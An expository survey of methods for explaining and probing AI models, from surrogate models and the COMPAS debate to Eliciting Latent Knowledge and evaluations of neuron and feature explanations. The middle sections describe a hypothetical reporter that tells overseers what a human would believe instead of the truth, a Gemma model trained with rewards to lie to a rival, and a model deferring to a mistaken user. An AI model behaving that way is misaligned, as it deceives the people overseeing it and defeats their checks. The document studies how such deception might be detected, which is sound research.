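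Rare outputs also make fidelity misleading. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, a surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 99%. Like a probe's accuracy, fidelity needs a baseline, which here is the score of a surrogate that always gives the most common answer.

### Two models to trust

If the auditor added a second question, about credit history, the tree could match the classifier on every decision. But then the bank would no longer need the classifier, since the tree would make the same decisions and anyone could read it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and could replace it, so an explanation that people need in addition to the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and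 Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the surrogate's only errors are outputs that differ from the classifier's. A refused immigrant who looked at the tree would see that it predicted "approve" and would know that it didn't explain the refusal. Comparing outputs cannot reveal when a surrogate gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

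Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model that gets the effect of age wrong can offset some of the error by giving weight to race. The linear model's dependence on race therefore doesn't establish whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

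Users of an explained black box also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. A short decision tree partly avoids an endless chain of explanatory models, because people can read it without a third one. But a tree can be readable and still match the classifier poorly. The evidence of a good match is the tree's fidelity score, which depends on the inputs someone chose for the test.

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, and reports that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data have meaningful features. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin's advice is good for courts and banks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Claude suspects it is being tested, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do what Claude does.

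### How much the proof proves

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere into a theorem. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let f be the model and g an explanation with

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs. Then there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x). The proof is short. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

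The proof is sound, but it guarantees only one disagreement and doesn't identify the input where it occurs. For example, suppose a classifier takes 20 yes-or-no facts, gives a yes-or-no answer, and has no description shorter than a full table of its 1,048,576 answers. A program that stores all but 1,000 of the answers, and outputs "no" for the rest, is nearly 1,000 bits shorter and disagrees with the classifier on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Rao also states a much stronger result for random functions, that an explanation even slightly simpler than the function will almost always disagree with it on at least a quarter of inputs. The shortened table is a counterexample, so that result cannot be right as stated.

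The theorem also concerns the complexity of the function, which can be far lower than the size of the network that computes it. If a network with a million parameters has learned exactly the bank's two rules, a tree with two questions can match it perfectly. So the theorem doesn't show that a module with fewer parameters than the studied model must be wrong. No algorithm can compute K for every function, so there is no general way to check whether the theorem applies. A low K also doesn't make an explanation legible, since a few lines of code can produce output that looks random even to someone who has read them.

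The surrogate and the classifier may also disagree on inputs that never occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter post about Rao's paper, gives the example of a retinal-scan classifier whose surrogate fails only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The post adds that this is reassuring only while the inputs stay the same. A new group of patients or type of sensor could produce inputs on which the surrogate fails. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error. The theorem about a single disagreement can't support that conclusion by itself, because an error on an input that nobody submits is negligible for most purposes.

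Rao's treatment of local explanations shows a different weakness of fidelity. If a model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, then within a radius r of an input, the output stays within L × r of its value at that input. For a small enough radius, a constant is therefore an almost perfect surrogate. This supports fitting surrogates locally, as LIME does, but it also means that a surrogate can have high local fidelity and explain nothing. For example, the statement that a bank refuses an application and all those very like it may be perfectly faithful, but it gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

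### False models that teach something

Scientists often learn from models that they know to be false, and philosophers have defended surrogates on these grounds. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but someone who learns the law still understands why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. The van der Waals equation corrects for both effects, which makes it more accurate but harder to use.

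On this view, LIME's errors can be useful idealisations. LIME gives most words a weight of zero, which is false but shows the reader that those words matter little, much as the ideal gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. An idealisation may even leave out things that matter. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, because these assumptions isolate the benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly gives little weight to large changes in an input, which suits a loan applicant who wants to know what a small rise in income would do.

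This is a good argument that an imperfect explanation can provide understanding, but it doesn't show that a given surrogate does. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, because they can measure gases directly. Users of a surrogate also need to know which inputs it holds for and which questions it can answer. The auditor's tree explains how debt affects most applicants but is useless for finding out how the bank treats immigrants. A linear model of COMPAS may accurately summarise how scores vary with race without showing whether the formula uses race.

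Conflicting surrogates are also a problem for the defence. LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, often identify different features as most important for the same decision. The two methods may be idealising different things, but a user who has to act on one explanation still needs a reason to choose it.

### Cheap models explaining expensive ones

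Applying LIME to a large language model is expensive because each explanation takes about 1,000 runs of the model. Explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead run LIME or SHAP on a cheap model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and use the result to explain GPT-4o. The explanation then relies on two stand-ins, because Qwen stands in for GPT-4o and a linear fit stands in for Qwen.

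Liu and colleagues report that a linear fit made from Qwen achieves over 90% of the fidelity of one made from GPT-4o itself, at 9.5% of the cost. To measure fidelity, they delete parts of each input text and count how often each fit correctly predicts GPT-4o's answer to what remains.

They also screen the proxies in two ways. Before using a proxy for a task, they test it on up to 50 inputs and accept it only if its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, so the headline figure partly reflects this selection. They then use the proxy only for inputs where it gives the same answer as GPT-4o, and pay for a direct explanation of the others. Their results for high-school chemistry questions show how much this second screen matters.

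| Source of the LIME explanation | Questions included | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | Relative to GPT-4o's own explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 80.4 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Those where both models agree | 73.4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All | 58.6 | 73 |

Even the direct explanations fail to predict GPT-4o's answer about one time in five, though chemistry is one of the harder subjects. On the sentiment of film reviews, explanations made from Qwen agreed with GPT-4o 89.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for explanations made from GPT-4o itself. It makes sense to exclude questions on which the models disagree, because an explanation of one answer cannot explain a different one, but this means the method saves least where the larger model differs most from the smaller one.

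Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to edit GPT-4o's prompts, a stronger test because it measures the effect on GPT-4o itself. They added misleading examples to the prompts until accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example that an explanation marked as harmful. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy recovered to 90.7% with the proxy's explanations and 91.5% with explanations taken directly from GPT-4o, while deleting examples at random left it at 79.6%. The proxy was less effective at finding examples that GPT-4o did not need. In chemistry, its explanations let them remove 41.0% of the examples in a prompt while keeping most of GPT-4o's performance, compared with 49.2% using direct explanations and 29.0% at random.

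Qwen is cheaper than GPT-4o and almost certainly smaller, but just as opaque. This isn't a problem here, because the researchers check Qwen's explanations against what GPT-4o does.

### Scoring explanations without an answer key

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the two usual ways of choosing between explainers that disagree. One compares each explanation with a correct one, which rarely exists. The other changes the features that an explanation calls important and measures how much the model's output moves. LIME chooses its weights in much the same way, by changing the input and observing the output, so this test favours LIME and similar methods. With suitable settings, LIME would get the best possible score by construction.

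An alternative, AXE, uses only real data. For each decision, it takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs "yes" whenever feature X₁ is positive, regardless of feature X₂. The data form four clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative values. For a case where both features are positive, an explanation that names X₁ scores close to 1 because the model outputs "yes" for all the neighbours it leads to, while one that names X₂ leads to a mix of "yes" and "no" and scores about 0.5.

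A surrogate can agree with a model on test inputs and still misdescribe it if someone designed the model to mislead explainers. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure AXE on ten such models, built from lending and criminal-justice data, whose decisions depended on race or gender. AXE always scored explanations that named the true feature above those that named a decoy. Two other measures, based on changing the inputs, failed to do so in three and seven of the ten cases, respectively. The researchers wrote the competing explanations, each with one important feature, so the test was simpler than a choice between real explanations. The decoys still scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so a false explanation could look respectable if the true one were not among the candidates.

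AXE also measures only whether a feature predicts the model's output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. If race and criminal history were closely enough correlated, an explanation that named race would score well for a model that used only criminal history. Rudin finds the same mistake in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. To tell the two features apart, a researcher needs cases in which they diverge. If the data contain too few, the researcher has to create some, which AXE does not allow.

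## The reporter that may say what a human would believe

Anyone who can run a classifier can check a surrogate's predictions about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when a module has to answer questions and nobody can check its answers.

In a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the start of a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the predicted video still looks fine. To predict that video accurately, though, the predictor has to infer that the swap will happen, so its activations must carry information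 about the theft. Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the theft in this sense, and they call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a module that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope the reporter will also answer correctly when they can't tell.

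### Two reporters with the same score

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on the simple scenes. A direct translator finds what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and converts it to "in the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator uses the activations only to recover the plan and the video, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator correctly answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still in the vault.

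The training data contain no such case, because nobody could have labelled it correctly. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because training then rewards the simulator for reproducing them and penalises the translator for answering correctly.

People could get better labels by staging thefts themselves and recording what they did. An ordinary observer would miss some of these thefts, so a reporter that simulates that observer would get some answers wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick the person staging the theft could have thought of. That reporter would pass the new test and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor might pick up such knowledge in training far more easily than anyone could explain it.

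They work by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a situation where it fails. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats a method. The counterexamples below therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

### When the simpler reporter is the wrong one

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, a preference built into training might. Simplicity looks like a good candidate. A translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people see the world. Training would then minimise

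errors on the labelled questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Let T be the complexity of the translator, H the complexity of the simulator, and E the errors that training charges to the translator because people mislabelled some scenes. The simulator copies those mistakes and has no errors. Training therefore prefers the simulator whenever E + λT > λH, which with perfect labels means whenever T > H.

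H depends on people, so it stays the same when researchers build a larger predictor, but T depends on how much the predictor's representation of the world differs from ours. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how large T could become.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor simulates individual cells, while the people in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while a simulator has to store only the rules for how the objects behave. Suppose there are five kinds of object, a pattern takes one bit per cell, and the rules take 2,000 bits. If each pattern has 100 cells, the translator needs only 500 bits, so the penalty selects the translator. If each pattern has 1,000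 cells, the translator needs 5,000 bits, so the penalty selects the simulator.

Training a separate reporter for each kind of question makes T smaller, but T can still grow larger than H. Limiting the capacity of small probes helped keep them from learning the task themselves. But a limit between H and T would do harm here, because it would allow the simulator and rule out the translator.

### Penalising time and inconsistency

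Researchers could penalise computation time instead. A simulator has to reason through the human picture of the world to answer even one question, while a translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But if people can answer the training questions with easy reasoning, the simulator's computation time is fixed, while the translator's may grow with the predictor because it has more to read. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive than the one about complexity, because training questions that demand hard enough reasoning might still favour the translator.

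A related idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the last stages of the predictor's computation, which contain the finished video. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor can determine what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that gives the human belief can therefore stop earlier than one that gives the truth.

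Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking action often corrupts the camera. When a plan includes this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance. People don't understand the action and give each a 1% chance. The diamond looks safe in about half of these scenes, and a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of scenes but almost never both, although two independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6%. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, so penalising the pattern would favour the translator.

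A dishonest reporter could get around this by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them until the suspicious correlations disappear. It would need to know where human beliefs are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that, and would use almost no computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage.

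The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes to ones that survived the counterexamples already listed, then found new counterexamples to them. One proposal was to require a reporter's answers to change smoothly as the predictor's activations change. If thieves raise a false screen in front of the camera faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe" as soon as the screen is too quick for the camera to catch, while the translator's answer stays the same. But a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change the activations only slightly but change what is true a lot, so the translator's answers would jump too.

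### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a version of the problem in which they could check the answers to hard questions. They trained each of eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and, when it mentioned Bob, to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

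The researchers trained linear probes on activations from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

The best kind of transferred probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's activations scored 0.87, so the transferred probe recovered about three quarters of the gap. Recovery varied widely by subject, with 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and only 40% on science questions.

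On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's own output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. When the prompt switched to Bob, probes in middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of data it was trained on. This rule needs no labels from Bob's questions.

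They also tried probes that learn without labels, by looking for a direction in the activations that separates a statement from its negation. Such probes could in principle train on the hard questions. But when they included all the questions in training, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15% for one method and to 36% for another.

A different approach is to flag unusual activations without trying to recover the right answer. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) later tested many such detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

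The results for Bob are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the human simulator. Most of Bob's mistakes follow crude rules that no thoughtful person would believe, so the experiment mainly tests whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output.

### What later tests found

A closer test requires a model that gives an answer because a person believes it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on true and false statements about facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well between these subjects. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had switched to the user's answer.

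A probe trained on all the data, including the switched answers, did well on all of it, so the activations held the information in a form that a linear probe could extract. But training this probe required labelled examples of the model deferring to a mistaken user, which the people guarding the diamond do not have.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated the ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could have learned to detect either. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

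Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A second linear probe, trained on correctly labelled conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a stored copy of the prompt, since the prompt states the secret value.

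Accuracy on conversations with allies did not reveal the problem. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

Methods for judging truth can be less reliable on harder questions, even when no deception is involved. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes transfer well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods that either learn from easy labelled questions or use no labels. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt included a character who agreed with one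 of two solutions to a maths problem. In a test of whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

The one partial success was a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. It ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Canavan and colleagues could measure all this because they had the correct labels. They warn that in real use, without labels, such a method could fail without anyone noticing.

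*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it to behave as if the oversight were ideal. The model must still extrapolate beyond the best oversight it had in training, and nobody can confirm that its answers there are true.

### What a small probe can still get wrong

Limiting a reporter to linear functions rules out a simulator that does all its own reasoning, because a linear probe is too simple to infer from a video what a person would conclude. But a predictor that has learned about people may already represent what they will believe, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse that representation. Such a probe could be as small as one that reports the truth, and just as accurate on every question that people can check.

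The limit on capacity still helps to show that an answer came from the activations, but not whether the probe found the model's estimate of the truth or its estimate of someone's opinion. Jayabahu's two probes were both linear, and telling them apart required correctly labelled cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differed. Denamganaï points out more generally that any experiment that labels an account of an activation as true either solves the ELK problem or assumes it away. Researchers can supply such labels for facts they have planted in a model or hidden from it. When only the model has the answer to a question, they have to assume that a probe that passed tests on those facts is still reading the same thing.

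## Explanations scored by what they predict

Some claims about a model's internals predict something measurable, so they are easier to test than a reporter's answer about a diamond, which nobody can check when the camera may be showing a fake. For example, to test the explanation that one part of a network responds to years, a researcher can run the network on new text and see whether that part responds to the years in it. Since 2023, researchers have used such predictions to score explanations that one language model writes about another.

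### Simulating a neuron

A neuron is a single unit in one layer of a network. It produces one number for each token of a text, and it fires on a token when that number is above zero. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

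1. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which the neuron fires most strongly, with its activity marked at each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. A simulator, which is also a language model, reads the explanation and other excerpts without the marks, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

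If aᵢ is the actual activity at token i, sᵢ is the simulated activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation is just "the word 'stop'". On the five words "Don't stop at stop signs", the actual activity is 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. The averages are 2 and 4. The top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √(80 × 120), or about 98, so the score is 0.61. On a text where every "stop" follows "don't", the same explanation would score a perfect 1. The score depends on whether the test texts include cases where the explanation is wrong.

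GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 of them got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Stronger explainers did better on average, though people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The method worked less well on larger models.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the limits that OpenAI listed still apply. The explanations describe which texts make a neuron fire, not how its firing affects the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might be counting sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

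### Testing the best explanations again

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using new sentences. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fitted the explanation.

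On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the strings that made it fire fitted the explanation. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one explained as colour words fired on "violet" but not on "magenta". The explanations did contain some information. On a measure that combines the two percentages, they averaged 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and scored zero when paired with random ones. But an explanation's original score did not help predict how well it did on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), partly because all 300 had similar original scores.

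The original scores were so much better because of how the test excerpts were chosen. Each score used ten excerpts, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in an excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

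1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the explanation would almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues sampled from everything the explanation covers, which exposes the error at once.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concept in the explanation. For example, if certain neurons represent the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They grouped neurons with similar explanations, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped the values of the best-scoring ones at the same time. On most tasks this changed the answer no more often than swapping randomly chosen neurons. Only the explanations about numbers did better.

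Neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones fired on the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations failed to identify them. The neuron may also be the wrong unit to explain, because Huang and colleagues found no task where changing just one altered the answer.

Explanations in English can be vague. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. Huang and colleagues would prefer a more formal language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested one, and its structured descriptions scored about as well as English ones on 520 features of GPT-2. The paper used the same model to write and judge the descriptions, as is common in this field, and argues that judging is easier than writing. But two runs of one model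 may agree on what a vague phrase covers when a human reader would interpret it differently, so the score could overstate what the reader learns.

### Detection and fuzzing

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

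activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d are the same for every text, and training keeps nearly all the weights z at zero for any one token. Each direction, together with its weight, is a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, a typical autoencoder splits activations of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, of which at most a few hundred are active at a time. The autoencoder is one interpretation module, and the explainer that describes its features is another.

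Simulating every token for that many features is expensive. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published two cheaper scores. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a mixed set of excerpts, then picks the excerpts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. At 2024 prices, scoring five excerpts for each of a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either detection or fuzzing.

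EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 excerpts that activate the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random ones that don't. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would be 50% for that scorer. The spread of excerpts also matters because explanations based only on the strongest activations were too narrow and did worse on weaker ones.

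The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. EleutherAI doesn't treat simulation scores as ground truth, and warns that simulation favours explanations that are too broad, like the one for the "stop" neuron. Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness when the inactive excerpts are random, because few of those contain "stop". Fuzzing was meant to be stricter, but the scoring model almost completely failed to recognise excerpts with the wrong tokens highlighted.

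When EleutherAI asked a model to write sentences that fit an explanation of a feature, the sentences for many explanations did not activate the feature. Some features can't be explained by the inputs that activate them. One activated on various function words and punctuation marks, but it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely.

Detection scores are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) relies on one to show that its new architecture has more interpretable neurons. GPT-4o-mini describes each neuron, then uses only that description to sort 20 new excerpts, half of which activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the new architecture and 56.5% for a small standard one, compared with 50% for guessing. Such comparisons need the same procedure for both models because pipeline choices dominate the variance in these scores, according to the full title of *Building Fast,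 Evaluating Slow* (2026).

### Good scores on untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang's probes could read parts of speech from a network whose upper layers had random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same check to explanations of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

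The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different input each time it occurred. Scores then fell to near 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

This control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features that fire on a single word. In one random network, a feature fired on "papers", whether the text was about court papers or abrasive papers. Such a feature is easy to explain, and the explanation can be perfectly accurate. A high score then shows that the explanation predicts when the feature fires, but not that the network learned anything.

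Heap and colleagues could separate the networks by measuring how many different words each feature responds to. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only trained models had features that responded to a wide range of words and still had high-scoring explanations. Entropy needs to be read alongside explanation scores, because the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst explanations.

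Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. In the other, autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because most words are rare and tied to a meaning, so its concepts are already sparse in the input. They also stress that their result is about average scores, and doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

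A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the studied model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the directions d at random values, and another fixed the part that determines which texts activate each feature. A third let the directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. Constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 on a detection test, against 0.90 for normal ones. Their scores were also close on finding single features that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts such as which country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

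The close match depends mostly on the third version, which is the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. The stricter versions did noticeably worse on several measures. With fixed directions, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of the features had explanations that scored above 0.7. So the metrics are clearly lower for a fully random autoencoder, but barely lower for one that has learned much less than it appears to.

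Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

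### Predicting the model's answers

An explanation can be right about a feature and still not help anyone predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of a model's answers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for simulatability, with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics such as hiring decisions, power seeking and flattery.

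The questions have no objectively correct answer. If they were about calculus, an explanation that taught calculus would help predict any competent model's answers, even if it contained nothing about the model. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions fill some blanks with phrases that never occur in the training questions. For each test question, a predictor, GPT-4, receives the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, and estimates the probability that the model will answer "yes". It never receives an explanation of the answer it has to predict, since that might give the answer away.

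The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. If the model answers "yes" with probability y and GPT-4 predicts ỹ, then

KL = y ln(y / ỹ) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) / (1 − ỹ))

For example, if the model's probability is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.6, the divergence is 0.09. Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small open models.

| What the prediction is based on | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
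|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the questions, without GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Ten answers, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Plus a similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Plus the model's own account of its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plus the words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Plus the words with the most influence, by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

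None of the explanations reliably improved on the ten answers alone. The largest improvement was on flattery, where contrasting questions lowered Flan-Alpaca's divergence from 0.19 to 0.15.

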